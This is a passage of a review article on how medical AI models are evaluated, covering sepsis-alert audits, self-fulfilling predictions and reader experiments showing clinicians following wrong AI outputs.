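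All of these were research models, and they are now old. Testing a model externally, on images from hospitals that did not supply its training data, exposes many shortcuts. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* cites a review in which most radiology models lost at least some accuracy on outside images. But a chest drain looks much the same in every hospital, so a model that relies on drains could pass an external test. To find that shortcut, someone has to think of it and score the patients without drains separately.

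LLMs rely on textual shortcuts. Gourabathina and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages without changing the medical facts, for example by adding typing errors, extra spaces or dramatic wording. The LLMs became roughly 7% to 9% more likely to advise patients to manage their condition at home. Bedi and colleagues (2025) took medical exam questions and replaced the correct option with "none of the other answers". A model that had worked out the diagnosis should have chosen the new option, but accuracy fell in all six LLMs, by about 9 to 38 percentage points, and fell least in the two trained to reason before answering. People also find such questions harder, so the result would have been easier to interpret if a group of doctors had answered the same questions.

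*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* also describes a test in which Hong and colleagues gave the same brain scan to five LLMs, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. One LLM mistook a stroke from a blocked vessel for a bleed and put it on the wrong side of the brain. Clot-dissolving drugs can treat a blockage but could kill a patient with a brain bleed. When the LLMs graded each other's answers, they disagreed about what the scan showed, which is a reason not to use one LLM as the only check on another. A test with one scan can't give an error rate, and newer models have replaced the ones in all three of these audits.

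### The Epic sepsis model before and after doctors suspected sepsis

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model at the University of Michigan, as described earlier, and also examined what its alarms would have added to ordinary care (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). The model's score crossed the alarm threshold in 6,971 hospital stays (18%). It flagged 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, but doctors had already given most of the 843 antibiotics on time. Only 183 had not received them on time, so staff would have had to respond to about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment was late.

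Epic had reported much better accuracy than this test found. One of the Michigan researchers said in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (University of Michigan IHPI) that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used billing codes to define sepsis. Billing codes are a poor guide to when sepsis began, which is the information an early warning system needs most.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined the timing in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. Using 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis, they evaluated version 1 three times, each time leaving out more of the later predictions. They treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a clinician already suspected sepsis.

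| Predictions included | AUC | Sensitivity | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the bottom row, 5% of the alarms were correct and about 5% of all patients had sepsis, so alarms at that stage identified sepsis no better than picking patients at random.

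The model's inputs included antibiotics, which helps to explain the pattern. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order raises the score. If the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis an hour later, an ordinary audit counts the raised score as a successful early prediction. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria.

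Leaked suspicion probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Part of the drop therefore seems to come from the difficulty of predicting sepsis early, when there is little data. The test was also strict, because a doctor who has ordered a lactate test, the most common first order, may still be undecided and could find an alarm useful. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Epic replied that other organisations had published evidence of the model's benefits for patients.

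These results no longer apply to hospitals that have switched to version 2, which Epic released in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, each of which had first adjusted the model to its own patients. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and between 0.80 and 0.90 when they counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. The most serious criticism of version 1 therefore does not apply to version 2. However, more than 100 organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025.

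False alarms remain common in version 2. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The audit counted patients as having sepsis only if they had a culture and antibiotics. Version 2 was already sending live alerts, so an alert could have prompted a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that made the alert count as correct. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the switch, which makes a large effect of this kind unlikely.

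A hospital can avoid this problem by running a model silently. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested an unadjusted copy of version 2 this way across 31,951 stays in three hospitals around Boston. The AUC was 0.86 when the evaluation used each patient's highest score. It was 0.62 when the evaluation checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each prediction, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Much of the gap arises because the usual method takes the highest score from the last eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, which ignores any false alarms on earlier days.

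Nurses and doctors receive alerts one at a time, so the lower figure is closer to their experience. Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one, as Wong and colleagues recommend. In the Boston data, eight hours of muting cut the AUC to 0.53, apparently because muting after early false alarms silenced later true ones.

Even a correct prediction may come too late to be useful. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read vignettes from eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose to start 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria, which many models use as their label. A model that predicts the label four hours ahead would make its prediction three hours after the clinicians' average start time. People reading a vignette about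 sepsis may suspect it sooner than people on a busy ward, so the real gap is probably smaller.

### How an accurate prediction can become self-fulfilling

Once clinicians act on a model's predictions, they change the outcomes that auditors use to judge it. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital uses tumour growth to predict who will survive six months, and stops treating the patients with a poor outlook. Fast-growing tumours kill sooner but respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who would have benefited from it.

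Suppose a model predicts that 100 patients with slow-growing tumours will survive and 100 with fast-growing tumours will die. When a model gives only two different predictions, its AUC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity.

| | Before: everyone treated | After: only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
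| Survivors whom the model predicted would survive | 60 of 100 (60%) | 60 of 80 (75%) |
| Deaths that the model predicted | 60 of 100 (60%) | 80 of 120 (67%) |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die, but the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, so an auditor who looked only at the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

A model can also help patients while its measured accuracy falls. Suppose a model divides 200 untreated people into a high-risk group, in which 30 of 100 will have a heart attack, and a low-risk group, in which 10 of 100 will. Doctors give the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk. There are 15 fewer heart attacks, but the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups now have more similar outcomes. A hospital that withdrew the model for poor accuracy would lose this benefit.

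Checking calibration would reveal a change in both cases. The radiotherapy model predicted 40% survival for fast-growing tumours, and only 20% of those patients now survive. But the hospital might respond by updating the prediction to 20%, which would make the model accurate again and the treatment look even more futile. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, a model that stays well calibrated after its introduction has not changed any group's outcomes. A hospital that wants the model to improve care should therefore expect its calibration to shift. Their proofs assume that the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, and that the model divides patients into two groups. Real hospitals are more varied, so a rising AUC alone does not show that a model is causing harm.

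*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a more realistic hypothetical example, in which a hospital withholds ECMO, a machine that does the work of failing lungs, from patients with less than a 10% predicted chance of survival. If the model puts stem-cell transplant patients below that threshold, their survival may get worse because they no longer get ECMO. Even if ECMO improved enough to save them, the hospital's records would not show it.

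A prediction can be self-fulfilling without changing the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that when a patient dies after doctors withdraw treatment because of a prediction, the illness might have killed the patient anyway. The records can't show whether treatment would have saved the patient. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. That would help, but it would leave the least data on the patients for whom doctors most often withdraw treatment.

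### Five misreadings

The asthma and radiotherapy examples both involve reading a risk score as a measure of treatment benefit. This is often a reasonable shortcut. If a drug cuts everyone's risk of a heart attack by a quarter, it lowers a 20% risk by 5 percentage points and a 4% risk by only 1. The shortcut fails when the treatment works better in some groups than in others, or when the predicted risk is low because similar patients were treated. Some clinical tools are built on this shortcut. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from overtreatment. No clinician took part in these audits, so it is an inference that individual clinicians make the same mistake when they see a score.

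Readers can also easily mistake a group frequency for a fact about one patient. In the Boston audit, 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis, but the figure was 23% among those under 34. A flagged 30-year-old belongs to both groups, and neither figure settles whether this patient has sepsis. Epic's score is not a percentage, although it runs from 0 to 100 and looks like one. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37, so a score of 30 would have set off an alarm at Michigan but not at Emory. Researchers have observed a closely related mistake with ordinary tests. Casscells and colleagues (1978) asked 60 doctors and medical students how likely a disease was after a positive result, and only 11 answered correctly. The claim that clinicians misread model scores in this way is still largely an inference.

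High average accuracy can hide poor performance on particular kinds of patients. The overall AUC in Boston was 0.86, but it was 0.75 among patients over 69, who accounted for more than half of the sepsis cases. The overall figure is higher partly because it includes easy comparisons, such as ranking sick 80-year-olds above healthy 25-year-olds. Errors on rare conditions barely affect an average. Studies of automation complacency suggest that people check dependable systems less, but they don't show that clinicians expect a model to be equally dependable on unusual cases.

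The clearest evidence is for the habit of treating the absence of an alarm as reassurance, and it comes from the prescribing experiment described earlier. Its participants were medical students, so the result may not fully apply to experienced doctors. The absence of an alarm is informative, but it does not rule out sepsis. In Michigan's 2026 audit, about 4% of all patients had sepsis, compared with about 2% of those version 2 did not flag. In addition, 30% of Michigan's sepsis patients met the criteria within the first hour and before a blood count was available, when the model could not yet give a reliable score, so no alarm would have appeared for them either.

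A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected a model's output, and clinicians may mistake it for a clinical explanation. If the colour covers a lung, for example, they may conclude that the model found disease there when it actually responded to a chest drain. Some maps also depend little on what the model has learned. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced trained networks' settings with random ones and found that several methods still produced similar-looking maps. Heat maps can still help auditors, for example by drawing attention to a hospital marker in the corner of an X-ray. In an experiment with deliberately biased models, explanations of this kind did not help clinicians resist the wrong outputs. Clinicians may have misread the maps, but they could also have ignored them.

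### Whether clinicians would have caught the errors

The asthma rule was never used on a hospital ward. The doctors recognised it as odd when they saw it written down, but a doctor using the neural network would have seen only a low risk score for one patient. Many would probably have admitted a breathless asthmatic patient anyway, but an audit can't show how many. It also can't show that a poor model does harm, because nurses may ignore an alarm once they have learned that nearly all its warnings are false.

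The newer sepsis audits have the same gap. At the threshold in the 2026 study, version 2 would give no alarm for 400 of every 1,000 patients with sepsis. If clinicians recognised 90% of those patients unaided, they would miss 40. If the lack of an alarm reassured them and they recognised only 70%, they would miss 120. The audit provides the figure of 400, but only a study that includes clinicians can show whether they would miss closer to 40 or 120.

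## Reader experiments in which some of the model's predictions are wrong

To find out whether clinicians catch a model's errors, researchers have to show them wrong predictions. They usually do this in a reader study, in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of cases with and without a model. The researchers score these interpretations against a reference answer from a better source, such as a biopsy, a later scan or a panel of experts. Because they know which predictions were wrong, they can score those cases separately.

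Some researchers write false suggestions and present them as a model's, so they can choose how many errors there are and what kind. Others use a real model's mistakes, which is more realistic but gives them less control.

The best designs also record each clinician's answer without the model. Often the clinician reads every case twice, once with the model and once without, several weeks apart so that memory of the first reading fades. Some experiments have no unaided reading, which makes their results much harder to interpret.

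### Planted errors in mammograms and patient vignettes

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists sort 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories, the standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

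| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) describes this as a fall in accuracy. But the two columns cover different mammograms, and the radiologists read none of them without a suggestion. If the 12 mammograms were unusually hard, some of the gap would have been there anyway. Difficulty is unlikely to explain a gap of 60 percentage points, though, and the inexperienced radiologists were also influenced more than the others by suggestions that were too high.

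A larger experiment from 2023 did measure clinicians' accuracy without a model. In it, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states reviewed written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Working alone, they were right 73.0% of the time. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3 points.

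The loss from the biased model was about four times the gain from the ordinary one, so a model doesn't have to be wrong very often to cancel out its benefit. The loss was still far smaller than the gap in the mammogram experiment. This may be because the clinicians could check the model against symptoms and laboratory results. Scores also had less room to drop than on a scale with several categories, because someone who guessed whether each diagnosis was present would be right about half the time.

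Both experiments showed that wrong advice can mislead even experienced clinicians. More recently, researchers have used real models' errors and studied more closely when clinicians follow them.

### Missed cancers and false alarms

Readers may respond very differently when a model misses a cancer than when it marks healthy tissue. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a July 2026 experiment by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers interpreted mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The final set of 60 cases included 14 cancers that the tool had missed and 14 healthy cases that it had marked as suspicious.

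On cancers the tool missed, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. These were omission errors, as in the prescribing experiment. Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer fixations on these images, 0.44 per second instead of 0.47. This drop is proportionally much smaller than the drop in sensitivity, so some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the tool had not marked it.

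On cases where the tool raised a false alarm, readers raised fewer false alarms with the tool than when reading alone, the opposite of what would be expected from automation bias. Their specificity on those cases rose from 21% to 39%. In one healthy case, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when reading alone, but only two did so after the tool displayed three marks with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Readers may have taken a low score beside a mark to mean that the area was not very suspicious.

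Alternatively, the readers may have become more reluctant to call anything suspicious. That would lower sensitivity and raise specificity together, as raising the threshold c does in signal detection theory. Everyone used the tool in the later round, so its effect is hard to separate from the effect of having seen the cases before.

Chen's team concluded that vendors should focus on reducing missed cancers, because readers may dismiss false alarms. This is reasonable for the readers they tested, but Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists were especially prone to follow suggestions that were too high. Readers also took longer on cases with more marks, with a median of 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more.

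### Whether heat maps help readers catch errors

In principle, a heat map should help a reader catch a wrong prediction by showing that the model responded to an irrelevant part of the image. The US vignette experiment tested this by randomly giving about half the clinicians image-based explanations. With the biased model, accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points among clinicians who saw explanations and by 11.3 among those who did not.

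The difference was not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the experiment does not show that the explanations were useless. They did not remove all of the harm, but they could have removed more than half of it or slightly added to it.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) showed readers a model's heat map separately from its answer. In 2021, they showed X-rays of arms and hands to 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones. Participants judged each image first without AI feedback, then with a heat map, and finally saw the model's answer for the whole examination, with a percentage for its confidence. The model had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations.

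On examinations with an abnormality, the heat map reduced people's accuracy from 65.9% to 57.6%, counting the two groups equally, a statistically significant drop. Heat maps from a poor model often highlight the wrong place, so they may have drawn attention away from the fracture, but the experiment did not test this.

Accuracy on the same examinations rose to 72.4% after participants saw the verdict. That rise is harder to interpret because participants had judged single views before the verdict, and a fracture may be visible on only one view. They had seen every view by the time the verdict appeared, which could have helped them even without a model.

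Showing a model's confidence as a percentage is no safer than showing a heat map if the model is badly calibrated. On one examination with an abnormality, Rainey's model was 99.3% confident in the wrong answer. Displaying a figure like that would make the error more persuasive, although Dratsch has suggested showing the probability of each output as a safeguard against automation bias.

*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested software that underlines sentences in notes about a child that match the diagnostic criteria for autism, then suggests a diagnosis by counting them. The 21 participants, some trainees and some fully trained clinicians, each judged two cases with the software and two without it. They were right on 57.1% of decisions with it and 66.7% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

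When the software's suggestion was wrong, participants were right in only 4 of 10 decisions. Underlining shows which sentences the software used, but a reader must still read the rest of the notes to find what it missed. A heat map has the same weakness when a model misses a disease.

### Experience protects, but only partly

The autism experiment found the largest difference between novices and experts. When the software was wrong, the trainees' accuracy was 0% and the trained clinicians' was 66.7%. But these figures come from only four decisions by trainees and six by trained clinicians. One correct answer would have raised the trainees' accuracy to 25%. In one of the two cases with a wrong suggestion, the researchers also accidentally left in a sentence stating that the child had autism.

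The radiography experiment was larger, and its results were in the same direction. When the model was wrong, students' accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points between their first answer and their last, and qualified radiographers' fell by 4.3. When the model was right, qualified radiographers' accuracy rose slightly more than students' (14.7 points against 13.0), even though the radiographers reported changing their minds less often. This suggests that they were better at judging when to change their answers, although the shift from single views to whole examinations also affects these figures.

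In the tumour-cell experiment described earlier, Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance with the absolute-distance version of the weight of advice, which runs from 0 to 1. They grouped the experts into four bands by years of experience, and reliance fell by about 0.06 with each higher band. Reliance would therefore be about 0.18 lower for an expert with more than 15 years of experience than for one with less than five. Only two participants were in the lowest band, so the estimate for beginners is weak.

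Rosbach and colleagues note that experienced pathologists may also reject good advice. In Dratsch's study, even the five most experienced radiologists gave the wrong category for more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions.

Clinicians' confidence is a poor guide to whether the model is misleading them. The experts in Rosbach's experiment were more confident with the model than without it, and they relied on it more for the estimates they felt surest about. In the autism experiment, confidence on a scale from 0 to 2 averaged 1.40 when the software was wrong and 1.31 when it was right.

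### Working against a clock

In theory, people rely more on a model when they are rushed, because checking its predictions takes effort. Earlier experiments outside medicine had mixed results, with some finding less reliance under time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues tested the effect of time pressure by giving their experts a ten-second countdown on half of the images.

The experts abandoned right answers equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 assessments each. In those cases, their final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe, but with only 19 cases in each condition and widely varying errors, a difference of this size could easily arise by chance.

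The evidence that the clock increased reliance in general is somewhat better. Average reliance, on the scale from 0 to 1, rose significantly in the statistical sense, from 0.48 to 0.54. But this measure is also affected by ordinary inconsistency between the two readings, which is probably greater when people have only ten seconds. Also, time pressure in a pathology department usually comes from the number of specimens waiting, rather than a countdown on each image.

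The model helped the experts even when they were rushed. It reduced their average error from 15.3 to 12.2 percentage points under time pressure, and from 13.6 to 11.7 when they had time.

### From a reading to a decision about a scan

Most reader studies measure only the diagnosis, but the harm from a wrong output depends on what the clinician does next. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, asked 231 doctors in Turkish emergency departments whether they would order a CT scan. The doctors saw 20 chest X-rays, half of them with a pneumothorax, first without and then with the output of commercial software.

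Doctors in this experiment often acted on an alert that contradicted their first answer. On the five X-rays with a subtle pneumothorax, they initially answered "no" 339 times. After seeing the software's mark, they chose a CT scan in 211 of those 339 instances (62%). Every output in the experiment was correct, so it can't show how doctors respond to a wrong one.

Ordering a scan is a fairly safe way to act on an alert, because the scan can show whether the alert was right. If the alert was false, the patient has had unnecessary radiation and a longer wait. When the model misses a pneumothorax, there is no similar safeguard, because a doctor who sees no mark has no new reason to order a scan.

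The study's main result is less reliable. The share of answers in favour of a CT scan rose from 8.1% to 26.7% after doctors saw the output. The opening question was mainly about whether a pneumothorax was present, so a doctor who answered "yes" and would also have ordered a scan counted as not ordering one. In about 30% of the answer pairs, the two answers contradicted each other, and without those pairs the share rose only from 11.5% to 16.7%. The increase is still interesting because 80.5% of the same doctors thought that such software could reduce unnecessary scans.

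### A trial in which the model was rarely wrong

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of PulmoFoundation, a model that analyzes slides of lung tissue. Eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases twice, four weeks apart, once with the model and once without it. Half of them started with the model. Accuracy was 83.2% without the model and 91.7% with it, and all eight pathologists were more accurate with it.

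The model was wrong on 15 cases, so 120 of the 5,264 readings involved a wrong prediction. Guo and colleagues counted an adoption as harmful if the pathologist was right without the model but gave the model's wrong answer with it. This happened in 12 readings, or 0.2% of the total.

Like the 7% in the tumour-cell experiment, that figure is a share of all readings, including those where the model was right. The same 12 cases give quite different percentages with other denominators.

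| Denominator | Readings | Harmful adoptions as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All readings with the model | 5,264 | 0.2% |
| Readings where the prediction was wrong | 120 | 10% |
| Readings where the prediction was wrong and the pathologist was right without it | 34 | 35% |

The bottom row shows how often pathologists resisted a wrong prediction. They kept the right answer in 22 of its 34 readings, a relative self-reliance of 65%. Guo and colleagues also report that the final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of the 120 readings (77.5%). This figure exaggerates the model's influence, because in 81 of those 93 the pathologist had also been wrong without the model.

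Even the 35% is uncertain, because it rests on 15 cases. Half of the pathologists also did the reading without the model second, so they had no earlier answer to abandon. People are also inconsistent from one reading to the next. In another 20 readings, a pathologist was right without the model and wrong with it even though the model's prediction was correct. Some of the 12 harmful adoptions may reflect the same inconsistency.

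Under-reliance was much more common than over-reliance. In 797 readings, the model was right and the pathologist was wrong without it. With the model, pathologists gave the right answer in 473 of these, a relative AI reliance of 59%, and remained wrong in the other 324. The model alone was right on 97.7% of cases, so the pathologists would have scored higher by always agreeing with it, but this may not hold in a hospital where the model is less accurate.

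All 15 of the model's errors were in the third of cases where its confidence was lowest. The pathologists did not see the confidence figures. Seeing these figures might have drawn their attention to those cases, but it would not have shown them which predictions were wrong, because the model was correct on about 94% of the low-confidence cases.

### Why the results differ so much

The share of all readings in which a clinician gives up a right answer for a wrong prediction is a product of three quantities:

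harm rate = share of predictions that are wrong × share of those the clinician gets right alone × share of those right answers the clinician gives up

In the PulmoFoundation experiment, the model was wrong on 2.3% of cases. Clinicians working alone got 28% of those cases right, and they gave up 35% of those right answers when they used the model. The harm rate was therefore 2.3% × 28% × 35%, or about 0.2%. If another experiment used a model that was wrong on 30% of cases, and clinicians working alone got 70% of those right, giving up the same 35% of right answers would produce a harm rate of 7.4%, close to the 7% in the tumour-cell experiment. That is about thirty times the PulmoFoundation rate, even though clinicians are equally likely to give up a right answer in both cases.

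| Experiment | Outputs that were wrong | Correct alone on those cases | Correct with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 30% after the first ten | Not measured | 20% to 46% |
| US vignettes | 50% (biased) | 73% (on other vignettes) | 62% |
| AuntMinnie, missed cancers | 23% | 71% | 39% |
| AuntMinnie, false alarms | 23% | 21% | 39% |
| Rainey and colleagues | 43% | 62% | 58% |
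| Guo and colleagues | 2% | 28% | 22% |

Clinicians' accuracy when working alone, shown in its own column, explains much of the difference. PulmoFoundation mostly failed on cases that pathologists also found hard. Without the model, pathologists were right on only 28% of the cases it got wrong, compared with 85% of the rest, so they had few right answers to change to wrong ones. The Nottingham readers could find most of the cancers that the tool had missed, so they had many more. A model that errs on the same cases as the clinician will therefore seem safe when the measure is how many right answers clinicians change to wrong ones.

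The error rate may also affect how much people trust a model. Rainey's participants saw a model that was often wrong, and their trust fell by 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 5. Their accuracy fell by only about 5 percentage points when the model was wrong. The Nottingham readers also saw many errors, but their accuracy fell far more. None of these experiments varied the error rate while keeping the cases the same, so we can't tell how much the error rate matters.

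When the errors appear could also matter. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment saw ten correct suggestions first, which gave them a reason to trust the system before the wrong ones appeared. This may be one cause of the very large gap, but the experiment couldn't test that because it had no comparison group that saw wrong suggestions from the start.

Clinicians also find some errors easier to recognise than others. A wrong BI-RADS category might be only one step away from the right one, and an estimate of 35% tumour cells doesn't look absurd when the truth is 20%. Rosbach's experts moved towards the model's figure even when it was worse than their own, though less than when it was better. A model that called an obviously healthy lung diseased would probably fool fewer people. Clinicians also spot errors more easily when they have a second source of evidence. The US clinicians had one,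 but Rosbach's experts didn't, because they saw no clinical background.

### How far the results apply to a hospital

The participants in these experiments could not go back and examine a patient, and their mistakes harmed nobody, which may have made them less careful than usual. In the radiography experiment, 43% of participants looked at the X-rays on a mobile phone, and only 3% used a diagnostic workstation. The low accuracy in that experiment is therefore weak evidence of how radiographers perform at work.

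Errors were also far more common in most of these experiments than they would be in screening. If 8 in 1,000 women have breast cancer and a tool marks 80% of the cancers, a radiologist would see a cancer that the tool missed about once in 600 mammograms. In the Nottingham experiment, the tool missed a cancer in almost one case in four. Readers who see errors that often may become suspicious of the tool, so the experiments could understate over-reliance on a reliable one. This concern does not apply to sepsis alerts, because most of them are false in ordinary use.

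According to Sánchez, the evidence of harm from reliance on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, which do not establish how large or lasting the effects are. That is a fair judgement of these experiments. They show that wrong outputs can lead clinicians to miss answers they would otherwise get right, but the percentages depend on the cases used and can't be applied to a hospital.

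Reader studies, such as those in which a radiologist reads 60 mammograms alone, also leave out colleagues, who can catch a mistake or make it worse. Simulated wards restore some of this interaction.

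## Experiments on how clinicians weigh a prediction against other evidence

A reader study shows whether clinicians reach the right answer with a model, but a clinician can be right by luck, for example by ignoring a prediction that happened to be wrong. Other experiments measure how much a prediction changes clinicians' beliefs and compare that with the change the evidence justified. Some researchers invent a disease so that they control all the evidence, while others use real X-rays and estimate statistically what a rational reader would have concluded.

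### A false label on fictitious patients

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would notice that an AI system had classified patients wrongly. They asked physicians to imagine treating a rare disease with a drug not yet proven to work. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients, one at a time. For each patient, the physician saw only a label, supposedly from an AI system, rating the patient's sensitivity to the drug as high or low. The physician then chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

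In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, the labels were meaningless because 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The right answer was 50 for both, the difference between the two recovery rates. The physicians rated the drug at 69.5 for the "high" group, where they had treated 89% of patients, and at 51 for the "low" group, where they had treated 56%.

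On average, the physicians rated the drug almost exactly right for "low" patients and overrated it for "high" patients. Most of the harm still fell on the "low" group. The average physician left about 13 of the 30 "low" patients untreated, and treating them would have cured six or seven more.

The second experiment used a drug that had no effect. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received it, so the correct rating was 0. The 118 physicians gave the drug to 78% of "high" patients and 37% of "low" ones, and rated it 67.6 and 47.2 respectively.

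In their first experiment, Vinas and colleagues measured how much physicians liked AI and how reliable they thought this system was. Neither attitude predicted how the physicians behaved, although the researchers had expected those with more favorable views to follow the labels more closely. The sample of 105 could have been too small to detect a modest effect.

### How choosing whom to treat shapes the evidence

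To judge a drug, a physician has to compare treated patients with untreated ones. In these experiments the physicians decided who went untreated, so the labels affected the evidence as well as the decisions. The average physician would have seen roughly the following:

| | Treated (of 30) | Recovered with the drug | Untreated (of 30) | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug, "high" | 26.8 | 18.8 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
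| Working drug, "low" | 16.7 | 11.7 | 13.3 | 2.7 |
| Useless drug, "high" | 23.5 | 16.4 | 6.5 | 4.6 |
| Useless drug, "low" | 11.0 | 7.7 | 19.0 | 13.3 |

When the drug worked, about 65% of "high" patients and 48% of "low" patients recovered, only because more of the "high" patients got the drug. This made the false label look accurate. A physician with only three untreated "high" patients also had few cases to compare with the treated ones, and a physician who treated all 30 had none.

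This can't explain the second experiment. Equal numbers recovered in the two groups, and the average physician saw 19 untreated "low" patients, most of whom got better. That was enough to cast serious doubt on the drug, yet the physicians rated it at 47 for the "low" group. They may have counted the patients who recovered after taking the drug, about 16 in the "high" group and 8 in the "low" group, and neglected those who recovered without it. Physicians who gave more doses tended to rate the drug more highly, but they may have given more because they already believed in it. Researchers could settle this by fixing in advance which patients receive the drug, so that both groups get the same number of doses.

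### Errors that persist after the AI is gone

People who pick up a model's errors may keep making them after they stop using it. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this with psychology students and online volunteers, not clinicians. Participants judged whether patients had a disease by deciding which of two cell colours was more common in images of invented tissue samples. A fictitious AI system gave correct advice on most images but was wrong on every image with one 40/60 mix of colours.

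These images were easy to classify. In the second experiment, participants who worked without the AI misclassified only about 6% of them, while those who had its advice misclassified 35%. After the advice stopped, the group that had received it still misclassified 18%, compared with 5% for the group that had never had it.

In the third experiment, the error rate was 37% with the AI and 33% afterwards, a drop that was not statistically significant. Another group did the task alone first, with an error rate of 7%, which rose to the same 37% when they used the AI. About four in five participants in this experiment said they had noticed mistakes in the advice.

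The participants may have learned a wrong rule from the AI. They also tended to classify new images with equal numbers of each colour in the direction of the AI's error, which supports this explanation. Alternatively, they may have stopped looking carefully and been slow to start again. The unassisted phase came straight after the assisted one, so the experiments can't show whether the errors would last for weeks.

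### What an invented disease can show

In experiments like these, the researchers know the right answer exactly, which is rarely possible on a ward. Using an invented disease also prevents physicians from relying on what they already know about a treatment. In Vinas and colleagues' experiments, only the label differed between the two groups at the start, so it must have caused the gap of about 20 points between the ratings.

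The evidence that the AI mattered is weaker, because neither experiment had a group that saw the same labels from a human doctor, or no labels at all. The team had earlier found the same pattern among internet volunteers using labels that were not attributed to an AI system. Even when no model is involved, people tend to believe that a useless treatment works if most patients recover on their own. The AI label can therefore explain why physicians rated the useless drug higher for one group, but it can't fully explain why they believed the drug worked.

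Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been sensible. Physicians learn to use classifications that others have tested, and nobody told the participants this one was untested. This is a better defence of their early decisions than of their final ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

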